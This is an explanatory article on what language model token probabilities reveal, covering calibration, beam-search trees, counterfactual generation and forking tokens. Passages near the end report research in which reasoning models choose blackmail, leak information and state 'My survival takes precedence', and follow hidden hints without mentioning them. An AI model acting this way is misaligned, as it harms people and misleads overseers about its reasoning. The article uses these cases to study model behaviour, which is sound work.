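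The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by probability, finds the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is right on 80 of 100 answers to which it gave a probability of 0.90, and on 60 of 100 to which it gave 0.60, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on MMLU questions, as measured by the probabilities it gave the letters A to D. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, made its calibration significantly worse.

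The newest measurements show the same pattern in other models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. This comparison requires base versions, so the models date from 2024 and 2025 and do not include today's strongest systems.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
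|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. The ECE rose by 0.158 on average, and the chat format accounts for only 0.027 of that. Preambles such as "Sure" can't explain the rise, because the prompt already began the model's reply with "Answer:".

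*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Base training penalises a model according to the probability it gave the actual text. If answers given a probability of 0.70 were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, and long training should make such an easy improvement. Training by reward has no such effect. Suppose that for some kind of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. A model that gives them in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52, counting 1 for each right answer. If it always gives the first, it earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

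Their experiments fit this account. In over 650 tests, base models that answered directly were mostly well calibrated, even when answers were grouped by meaning. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one trained further on example replies were better calibrated than the one trained on people's preferences between replies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

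Post-training sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models at sorting users' requests and found the post-trained version less calibrated in five pairs but more calibrated in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 with post-training. The models wrote their answers as free text, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for single-letter answers, but they do show that no fixed correction would work for all post-trained models.

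Some high probabilities have nothing to do with correctness. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, mention that Llama-2-13B-chat gives "5" a probability of over 60% when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. *LLM-FACETS* would colour that 5 light green, although any other number in the range would be just as correct.

### When the probabilities are informative

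For short answers with fixed labels, token probabilities can be a good guide. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at that probability, so the same number on a user's screen would have reflected very different accuracy in the two models.

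Fixed labels such as A, B, C and D help because "B" has no common paraphrase to compete with it. The label also has to come first in the reply, and no two labels can begin with the same token. A user can check whether the label is likely to come first by adding up the labels' probabilities. If the four letters total 98%, preambles hardly matter. But if "Sure" has most of the probability and the letters total only 5%, their ranking applies to a reply that the model would rarely write. The probabilities should also be the raw ones, from before temperature is applied, because at temperature 0 a processed list would show 100% for whichever answer the model gave.

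Calibration also depends on whether the model answers immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned through maths problems before answering. On school-level problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the samples was far lower than that accuracy.

Finally, someone has to compare the model's probabilities with how often its answers were right on similar questions. If the probabilities are too high, a simple correction is to recompute them at a higher temperature, chosen using questions with known answers. At a temperature of 2, two labels at 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.81 and 0.19. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that this improved the calibration of two preference-trained models, though additional training designed to improve calibration did better. A hospital that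 sorts thousands of reports into five categories could make such a correction, but it would be much harder for a general chat product, because users ask every kind of question and most of those questions have no answer key. Even a corrected probability applies only to the label. If the model writes "C" and then a paragraph of reasons, the probabilities of the words in that paragraph are again split among different ways of saying the same thing.

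## generAItor: previewing where another word would have led

A list of alternatives covers only one token, so even a well-calibrated probability for "cold" doesn't show the sentence that would have followed it. generAItor, the tool from Spinner and colleagues, displays that text as a tree. The prompt is at the left, branches of tokens extend to the right, and a label on each connecting line gives the next token's probability. The user can edit or delete any token, or have the model continue from it. The tree records a beam search, so readers need to know how that search chooses which branches to extend.

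### A beam search by hand

Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width.

In the soup example, with a beam width of 2, the first word is "hot" (0.67), "cold" (0.24) or "green" (0.09). Suppose many words can follow "hot", including "and" (0.30) and "but" (0.25), while "again" follows "cold" with probability 0.90. After "hot and", the most likely words are "salty" (0.40) and "spicy" (0.35). After "cold again", the next word is "today" (0.55) or "tonight" (0.45).

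| Step | Most probable candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot 0.67, cold 0.24, green 0.09 | hot, cold |
| 2 | cold again 0.216, hot and 0.201, hot but 0.168 | cold again, hot and |
| 3 | cold again today 0.119, cold again tonight 0.097, hot and salty 0.080, hot and spicy 0.070 | cold again today, cold again tonight |

After the third step, both surviving continuations begin with "cold". The "hot" branch stays on the screen but has stopped growing, or "stalled". generAItor outputs the most probable of the deepest branches, here "The soup was cold again today".

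If the same model sampled its words from its probabilities, it would call the soup hot 67% of the time. The two surviving texts have a combined probability of about 0.22, so more than three quarters of sampled continuations would match neither. "Hot" loses in the search because its probability is split among many continuations, as the probability of Paris was split among several wordings. The long branches of the tree are the most probable sequences the search found, but a branch's length does not show how often the model would write the branch's first word.

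The search can also miss the most probable sequence. In step 2 it dropped "hot but" at 0.168. If "bland" follows with a probability of 0.90, "hot but bland" has a probability of 0.15, higher than either sequence the search kept. With a beam width of 3, the search would have found it.

Spinner and colleagues argue that the tree leaves out nothing important and invites no false rationalisation, because it represents the search algorithm directly. That is a fair claim about text generated with beam search, but a chat model that draws its tokens at random uses a different procedure from the one the tree shows. Highly probable text can also be poor. In their example, GPT-2 continues "The United States of America" with "is a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants", and the user has to switch to the second-best branch to escape the loop.

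### Ten users and a second demonstration

Six people with no expertise in language models each spent 15 to 25 minutes using the tool alongside a researcher to write a short article about the United States. All of them found it easy to use. The tree helped them notice and discard repetitions, and the alternative paths gave them ideas. They also thought the tool took too much manual work, and one felt the model was "working against him".

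Four computational linguists then used the tool to examine how two small open models handled negation and whether they showed social biases. They liked how the tree organises probabilities and alternatives. One objected that when probability is spread over many tokens, the few visible branches are misleading because the tree omits others that are nearly as probable. In Berry's example, a tree of width 2 starting at Gemini's twenty-sixth token would branch into "the" and "through" and omit even "concerning", the word that Gemini wrote. The linguist suggested letting users call up a much longer distribution, perhaps of 500 tokens.

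Both studies collected opinions, and neither included a comparison tool or questions with right answers. They show that people can work with the tree and mostly like it, but nobody tested whether a user would look at the soup tree and realise that the model usually writes "hot".

The linguists mainly used a mode that puts trees for slightly different prompts side by side. In one of the built-in comparisons, GPT-2 predicts that John wants to become a lawyer after his degree and Jessica a nurse. A search selects each job, and a tiny change in the probabilities can change which job it selects. If "lawyer" led "nurse" by 0.050 to 0.049 for one name and trailed by the same margin for the other, the trees would show different careers. Spinner and colleagues sensibly present such findings as hypotheses for later experiments.

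Spinner, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Unwritten*, use the same tree to study how prompts affect a model's output. In their best example, they asked a small model called RedPajama which red berries grow on small green bushes, and "raspberries" was not among its top three candidates. When they added an instruction not to use the word "raspberries", it became the most probable answer. A user who saw only the second answer would know that the model had not followed the instruction, but comparing the two trees shows that the instruction raised the word's probability.

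Another example is less convincing. When a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was asked whether human surveillance is good or bad, its most probable branch was a refusal, while other branches brought up the Chinese government. Some tokens had probabilities above 99%, which Spinner and colleagues take as a sign that the model was trained on repetitive examples. But most of the words in any stock sentence are nearly certain once it has begun, so these probabilities are weak evidence about how the model was trained.

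The generAItor paper also counts the relevant words in less probable branches. When RedPajama continued a sentence about the world economy for 100 steps, the main branch had 27 country names, the first runner-up branches had 41 and the second runner-up branches had 30. This supports the paper's point that a single output hides a lot of material. It doesn't show that a typical runner-up has more country names than the main branch, because there is only one main branch and every fork can add another first runner-up. Lower-ranked branches had only five country names in total, and the paper concludes that a beam width above 4 is rarely worthwhile.

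### Branches in TokenScope

Each time the user replaces a token, *TokenScope* requests one continuation and adds it to its graph as a branch. The replacement can be a listed candidate or the user's own text. Unlike beam search, *TokenScope* doesn't discard branches for being less probable than others, so an improbable branch can grow as long as any other.

The user also chooses whether the model continues greedily or by random sampling with or without a filter. *TokenScope* calls all such branches counterfactual, though the settings are suited to different questions.

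### What the model "would have said"

Suppose a model has written "The soup was hot" and a few more sentences by random sampling, and a user changes "hot" to "cold". There are three ways to produce the rest of the text, and an interface could describe the result of any of them as what the model would have said.

The greedy continuation is the same every time, which is convenient, but random sampling may rarely produce it. In the toy model, the greedy path from the start is "hot and salty", which sampling would produce only 8% of the time.

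Randomly sampling a new continuation after "cold" many times shows each ending as often as the model would write it. But a single ending may differ from the original because of the new random draws, not the new word.

The remaining option is to change the word but keep the random draws that produced the original text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of an answer that reads "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." If the user changes "blue" to "purple" and the program makes fresh draws, the next sentence might be "Thanks for asking." If the program reuses the original draws, it might be "It is the color of lavender." Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the word "counterfactual" only for text generated with the original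 draws. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished intervening in a process to see what happens next from working out what would have happened on a particular past occasion.

Keeping the draws requires a rule that connects random numbers to tokens. Both papers use the Gumbel-max rule. For every token v in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number g_v from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and then selects

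token = argmax_v (log p_v + g_v)

which means the token with the largest sum. Over many draws, this rule picks each token exactly as often as its probability p_v requires, so it gives the same results as ordinary sampling. Its advantage is that the random part, g, is separate from the model's part, log p. A program can therefore change one and hold the other fixed.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the draws are 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B. In the first row of the table, the rule picks A. The other rows show what happens with the same draws if an earlier edit has changed the probabilities.

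| Probabilities of A and B | log p + g for A | log p + g for B | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.30 = −0.06 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.30 = −0.39 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | B |

If the edit makes A more probable, the rule must pick A again, whatever the draws were. This property, called counterfactual stability, removes changes that are due only to chance. With fresh draws, B would appear 30% of the time in the second row, even though the edit made A more probable.

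### Replaying the draws

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. They then renamed the captain Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random draws, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original draws, it stayed almost identical until the captain reached the island, where Maeve instead reunited with a lost love. Since the draws were the same, the new name must have caused the change of ending. But this was a single set of draws, and with another set the name might make no difference or might turn a happy ending sad.

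They repeated the comparison on answers to 2,000 user questions from two models, changing one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. At every setting they tried, continuations that reused the original random draws stayed closer to the original answer than continuations with fresh draws. A tool could use the method by storing the state of its random number generator at each token, which takes little memory. Restarting with the same seed isn't enough, because the program would then use the draws from the start of the answer for tokens in the middle.

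Most existing text comes without stored random draws, but Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to sample draws that would have made the model write exactly that text. They used this method to study changes to the model itself, including an edit meant to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 of the original model's sentences that placed the museum in Paris and replayed the draws through the edited model. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the new sentences, and Paris remained in the rest. Other details changed too, such as a founding in 1308 by "Bernard le Gendre" that became one in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

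Replayed text is biased towards the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replay always gives the original token a higher probability than the model now does. In the two-token example, suppose the model wrote A when its probability was 0.6, and an edit then lowers that probability to 0.5. Fresh draws would give A half the time, but replay gives it 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the time across all the draws that could have produced the original A. This bias may be why some of the sentences still mention Paris. It also means that a user who changes a word and sees very similar text can't conclude that the word hardly mattered.

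The result also depends on the sampling rule. Another common rule lays the tokens end to end on a scale from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and selects the token where a single random number falls. Suppose "hot" has 0.50, "cold" 0.30 and "green" 0.20, in that order, and the number is 0.55, which selects "cold". If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the same number selects "hot". The Gumbel-max rule would have kept "cold", since "hot" and "cold" both rose by a fifth and "green" fell. In normal use, each token appears equally often under either rule, so the right replay cannot be determined from ordinary output, however much is collected. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max rule as simple, well established and stable, but the right replay for a particular product depends on the rule its sampler uses.

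This kind of preview suits a writer who likes most of a text and wants to change a few words, which is one of the uses Chatzi and colleagues suggest. Someone who wants to know what usually follows a word needs many fresh samples from the model.

### How much one preview shows

Suppose that after an alternative word the model reaches answer B 60% of the time. A single fresh preview will show a different answer 40% of the time, and the user can't tell whether the answer shown is the most likely one.

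Comparing the preview with the original answer can mislead users further. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 60% of the time whichever of two words it uses earlier, the choice between those words has no effect on the answer. Yet the original answer and a fresh preview will disagree in 48% of cases (2 × 0.60 × 0.40), and users who see the answer change could easily attribute the change to the word they clicked.

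With 30 previews, the standard error of a 60% rate is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. If two words are compared using 30 previews each, the standard error of the difference is nearly 13 points. An observed gap of 60% against 40% would be suggestive but could still be chance. Reducing the standard error for one word to 3 points takes about 270 previews, and researchers who resample at every token of an answer need that many for each token.

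A single preview can show that a continuation is possible, which is often all a writer or software tester needs to know. If the text after "through" makes the same argument about Calvino as the original did, the model can make that argument without the word "concerning". If a preview contains a dangerous instruction, the model can produce that instruction from the point where the preview begins.

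### Continuing from a word the model did not draw

Every preview starts with a word chosen by someone other than the model. The model could easily have written a word with a probability of 24%. But if the word had a probability of 0.1%, or the user typed it in, the model is continuing a text it would almost never have produced, and it may continue as if the word were a mistake.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of outside sentences and a model's own sentences on reasoning traces, the text that reasoning models write before answering. In the test scenarios, models sometimes choose to blackmail someone or leak information, and the researchers added sentences that might deter them, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces changed the rate of blackmail and leaks very little. To get the model's own sentences,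 the researchers resampled at the same point until it produced one with the right meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the text around them, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

Models can also repair what a user inserts. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning traces of nine open-weight models with false facts, wrong steps, random characters and other changes, using only problems the models had already solved. In most cases, the majority of the eight continuations sampled after each change still reached the right answer, though random characters and irrelevant text could more than triple the length of the trace. A preview that starts from an odd word may therefore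 end in the original answer because the model recovered from the disruption. It would then show how the model handles a disruption, which may differ from how it continues after producing a similar thought itself. A preview would be easier to interpret if it displayed the probability of the word it started from.

A preview is also poor evidence about why the model produced its original word. In the article about America written with generAItor, the user replaces an invented population figure of 1.5 million with "331 million people" and adds the country's GDP. The model then writes that America is the largest economy in the world. That sentence follows from the user's figures and doesn't explain why the model first wrote 1.5 million. Similarly, if a user changes "Yes" to "No" at the start of an answer and gets three good reasons for "No", the model wrote those reasons to fit the user's word.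 To learn what made "Yes" more probable, the user has to change something in the question instead and see whether the probabilities change.

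## Forking Paths: finding the words that change the answer

A preview follows one alternative from one position. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) followed every probable alternative at every position of an answer and sampled many continuations from each. They were looking for forking tokens, which are single tokens that greatly change the distribution of final answers when replaced by a probable alternative. They used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper came out in December 2024, but most later work on the subject builds on their method.

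### Resampling at every token

GPT-3.5 is told to think step by step and first writes a base answer greedily. At each position in that answer, the program takes up to ten of the most probable tokens, drops any with a probability below 5%, and has GPT-3.5 write 30 continuations from each remaining token. Gemini 1.5 Flash then extracts the final answer from every continuation.

For a token w at position t, the outcome distribution o_{t,w} gives the share of each final answer among the continuations that start with w. Weighting these shares by the tokens' probabilities, as in the soup example, gives the distribution of final answers just before the model writes position t:

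o_t = Σ_w P(w | text before t) × o_{t,w}

The table uses invented figures for a question about an actress.

| Next token | Probability | Continuations ending in Robin Tunney | Continuations ending in Mia Sara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.45 | 2% | 96% |
| Robin | 0.40 | 98% | 1% |
| the | 0.15 | 60% | 20% |

Choosing the most probable next token can make the most probable answer unlikely. Before the token is chosen here, Robin Tunney's share is 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.60, or about 49%, and Mia Sara's is about 47%. Greedy decoding picks "Mia", and Robin Tunney's share falls to 2%.

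The method is expensive. If an answer has 150 tokens, and the program tries two tokens at each position with 30 continuations of 100 tokens each, the model has to write 900,000 tokens. In practice, the method used about a million tokens per answer, which cost $2 at GPT-3.5's prices.

### Mia Sara and Robin Tunney

The two names come from a real case, a question in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. This one depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome among continuations from the first part of GPT-3.5's answer. At token 34, the model named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and from there nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The base answer also placed her in a film she did not appear in, but only after the outcome had changed.

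Bigelow and colleagues compared this with three simpler ways to measure the model's certainty. Among 300 answers resampled from the start, Robin Tunney was the most common. When they added "Therefore, the answer is:" to the end of the base answer, GPT-3.5 gave Mia Sara a probability of nearly 100%. It also gave a figure near 100% when they asked for its confidence as a percentage.

A user who clicks on the name at the end of such an answer therefore sees a probability close to 1, although the model would more often have named someone else. That figure is correct as a next-token probability, because hardly any other name can follow a paragraph about Mia Sara. The list at token 34 is the informative one because it shows "Robin" as a probable alternative, but the user would have to know to click there.

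### When a bracket changes the answer

Sometimes the list at a fork does show the rival answer. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 set up an equation that comes to 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but then wrote 9.8. The digit "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. A user who clicked on the "9" would have seen a reason to check the calculation.

Another case, from the school maths set GSM8k, is much harder to spot. After the words "weekly consumption", the model could either open a bracket to add a detail, such as a unit, or continue with "by". The most common final answer was 3,528 after the bracket and 504, a seventh of that, after "by". Both are wrong. The correct answer, 21, was the most common outcome at the start but had disappeared before this point.

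In the list, this fork would look like a choice of punctuation, as harmless as the choice between "through" and "concerning" in Berry's example. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such forks may mean the model settles on its answer while writing, though a fork alone can't show that the model had no plan.

### How often answers fork

To find forks automatically, the program measures how far each o_t is from the starting distribution, which gives one number per token. A statistical model then fits straight lines to this series and estimates whether it contains abrupt breaks, or change points. This method can miss a fork where the outcome switches between two answers equally far from the starting distribution, because the number stays the same.

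A second measure, survival, estimates how likely the model is to get through an answer without sampling a token that would have changed the outcome. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of the tokens at position t whose outcome distributions differ from the base token's by more than a set threshold. With two equally likely answers, the threshold behind the figures below requires a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8. The paper prints the survival formula as 1 − Π h(t), but multiplying hazards gives an ever smaller number, so this would rise towards 1 as the text gets longer. The paper's survival curves fall, which matches the standard formula:

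S(T) = Π_t (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is 0.05 at each of 30 positions, survival is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. Small hazards at individual positions add up over an answer.

| Task | Answers with at least one change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (is the coin still heads up?) | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
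| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |

Most tasks had only 30 questions, so the difference between 27% and 43% could easily be chance, though the difference between 0% and 63% is unlikely to be. The 63% is also less dramatic than it looks, because many of the LastLetter breaks come where the model writes out the final letters, and the outcome is bound to become certain once the answer is written.

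CoinFlip's mean survival of only 0.20 is puzzling, because Bigelow and colleagues describe most of its outcomes as fixed from the first token, so few probable alternatives should have changed them. The low figure may be partly due to their formula, which weights each continuation by its probability even though sampling already makes probable continuations more frequent. If two 100-token continuations differ by 0.1 in average logprob per token, the more probable one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so a single continuation can dominate the 30 sampled.

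### The same experiment with more samples

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The study used 100 MMLU questions and 200 continuations per alternative, totaling 1.77 billion tokens. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

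For two questions, they raised the number of continuations from 20 to 1,000. The outcome distribution had seemed to jump at almost every token, but with the larger sample it was nearly flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few abrupt changes. Disagreement between separate batches of samples shrank almost exactly as random sampling error should. So the forks are real, but most of the smaller jumps were noise, and GPT-3.5's answers were probably steadier than the 2024 charts suggested.

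Because the true curve is mostly smooth, the program can pool the counts from neighbouring positions and stop pooling wherever it detects a break. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that this locates forks equally well with about a quarter of the computation. Skipping positions saves more computation but locates the forks less precisely, and the program effectively missed them when it resampled only every sixteenth token. A chat product could hardly run this analysis for every answer, but a researcher could run it for an important one.

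### What a token's probability can rule out

Suppose the token that the model writes has probability p. Let a be the share of continuations that reach a particular answer after that token, and b the average share after all the others. Before the token, the share is q = p × a + (1 − p) × b. Subtracting gives

a − q = (1 − p)(a − b)

Since a and b both lie between 0 and 1, writing the token can't change the share by more than 1 − p. A token with a probability of 54% can change an answer's share by up to 46 percentage points, and one with a probability of 99% can change it by at most 1 point. This assumes the sampler draws from the listed distribution.

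The alternatives list is therefore useful for ruling out forks. If the top candidate has a probability of 99%, the user can skip that position. A lower probability means only that a fork is possible. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the base token's probability and the chance that their model placed a change point there, so colouring the improbable words would not have revealed the forks. They also found change points at some highly probable tokens. Where the probability was close to 1, the change point must have been noise or have belonged to a nearby token.

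The same arithmetic casts doubt on part of a larger study. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven open models solve 230 maths problems and sampled 64 continuations after every token to find "cliffs", where the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls sharply. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B factorised 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, and the chance of a correct answer collapsed at a "7" that should have been a 3. To test the cliffs, they restarted wrong answers just before and just after the first cliff. On school problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 60% right when restarted before the cliff and 23% when restarted after it.

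However, nearly half of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B, the largest Qwen model tested, were at top-ranked tokens with probabilities of about 99% or more. Such a token can lower the success rate by 1 point at most, but the test for a cliff required a drop of at least 18 points, so these cliffs are most likely false alarms. When the true success rate stays at 50%, the test would report a cliff by chance about once in 360 tokens, and a worked maths solution can easily be that long. False alarms would also help explain why training models to avoid these cliffs improved accuracy less than training on the others.

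The remaining cliffs suggest that not being the top-ranked token is a better marker than low probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sampler selected a lower-ranked token at only 4.8% of positions, but these positions accounted for 52.8% of the cliffs. Top-ranked tokens at uncertain positions made up 28.3% of the text but only 25.2% of the cliffs. A display could mark the lower-ranked tokens without extra computation, though most of them would still be harmless.

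An unlikely word can also lead to a correct answer. *Token-Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces*, an informal post with three hand-picked examples, describes a Qwen3 reasoning model recalling an anatomical fact that begins with the word "anterior". The word had a probability of 14%, and writing the fact raised the success rate from about 30% to 80%. Each rate comes from only 20 samples, but the change lasted for many tokens. The *LLM-FACETS* scale would color the word red, even though it began the fact that helped the model.

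### Does entropy find the forks?

Entropy would be a convenient substitute for resampling because it needs no extra sampling. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. More than half had an entropy below 0.014 bits, so the top token had over 99.8% of the probability. The calculation above rules out a fork at those positions. The paper calls the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, above about 0.97 bits, "forking tokens". Typical examples are "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose".

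This definition is looser than the one in the 2024 experiment because it does not require that replacing the token changes the answer. Wang and colleagues showed that these tokens matter for training. When they trained models by rewarding correct answers, updating only on the high-entropy fifth of tokens worked about as well as using every token for an 8-billion-parameter model, and clearly better for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training only on the other four fifths made results much worse. However, a group of tokens can be useful for training even if most of them don't affect any particular answer.

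Many high-entropy tokens probably don't change the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labelled the planning tokens in reasoning traces. Most of these had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the rest only varied the phrasing.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two kinds of choice mathematically. They divide the vocabulary into connecting words and formatting, which they call scaffold, and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then

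H = H(s, 1 − s) + s × H_scaffold + (1 − s) × H_content

The first term is the entropy of choosing between scaffold and content, and the others are the entropies within each group, weighted by the group's probability. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue a sentence with a connective or a number. Four connectives are equally likely, but only one number is possible. The entropy at this position is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0, or 2 bits. At another position, the model must write a number, and 12 and 7 are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Raw entropy is higher at the first position, although the number is uncertain only at the second.

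In models trained on maths or distilled from reasoning models, scaffold tokens made up 26% to 41% of the high-entropy tokens. But a display can't just ignore connectives, because "Wait" may lead the model to recheck its work. Papamichalis and Ruane found that in one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried information about the next content word.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tested entropy by generating 16 continuations from each of the five positions where entropy had jumped the most and the five where it had jumped the least. The number of different final answers divided by the number of continuations was 0.63 after the large jumps, about 1.36 times the ratio after the small ones, which is a modest difference. A position can also have varied continuations without being a fork, because the model still has all its later choices to make.

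The kinds of token identified as branching points also differ between methods. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the most common branching points in maths were symbols and digits such as "=", "+" and "5", rather than connectives. Entropy is best used to choose which positions to resample, since it rules out more than half of the text without extra computation.

### Whole sentences and gradual influence

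Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, so some researchers resample at each sentence instead of each token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from continuations that replaced it. They counted only replacements with a different meaning, because a paraphrase reveals little about whether the sentence mattered.

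Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations. A method that needs less compute, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, had identified the calculations as more important. Suppose the model plans to convert a number to binary and then nearly always does so correctly. Forced answers improve only after the conversion, so the conversion looks decisive. Resampling shows that the outcome was already likely once the plan was in place. A display that tracked forced answers through a trace would therefore tend to mark the decisive step too late.

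Removing a sentence may have little effect if the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. In their blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. A reader of the trace might easily have thought that "My survival takes precedence" was the reason for that choice. Planning sentences were harder to remove and had more effect on it.

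Some influences on an answer are spread over many words instead of acting at one fork. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, each with a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint and resampled from there. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over many sentences. Across the traces they collected, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A user who clicked on every word of a trace that followed the hint would find many small choices that favored the hinted answer, but no single one that explained it.

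### Predicting the outcome from inside the network

Resampling might be unnecessary if the network's internal numbers already showed which answer it was likely to reach. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the distribution o_t from the numbers in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The probe's error, measured by KL divergence (0 when two distributions match exactly), was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

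The text so far also helps predict the outcome, so they trained another probe on a different model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same words. Its error was 0.19. They take the gap between this and the Llama probe's error as a sign that Llama's internal state contains information about its own likely answers that the text lacks. That is plausible, but Gemma is also the smaller model and may represent the text less well. The test covered ten questions and held out individual tokens. If neighbouring tokens from the same answer were in the training data, the task was easier than predicting forks in a new answer.

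A second experiment tested whether adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal state could change the outcome. In a problem about the price of a book, this could often push Llama towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, before the model wrote "loss" at token 114, but almost never afterwards. Resampling had found a fork at the same word.

If such probes also work on new questions and larger models, a company could run one while its model writes and mark the likely forks with very little extra computation. Users of a closed model couldn't build this, because the probe needs the model's internal activations and the company returns only text and, at most, a few logprobs.

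## A rhyming couplet: plans that the alternatives list does not show

Zur and colleagues used a network's internal activations to predict its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used activations to find out how a model arrives at a rhyme. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model, choosing the most probable token each time, wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

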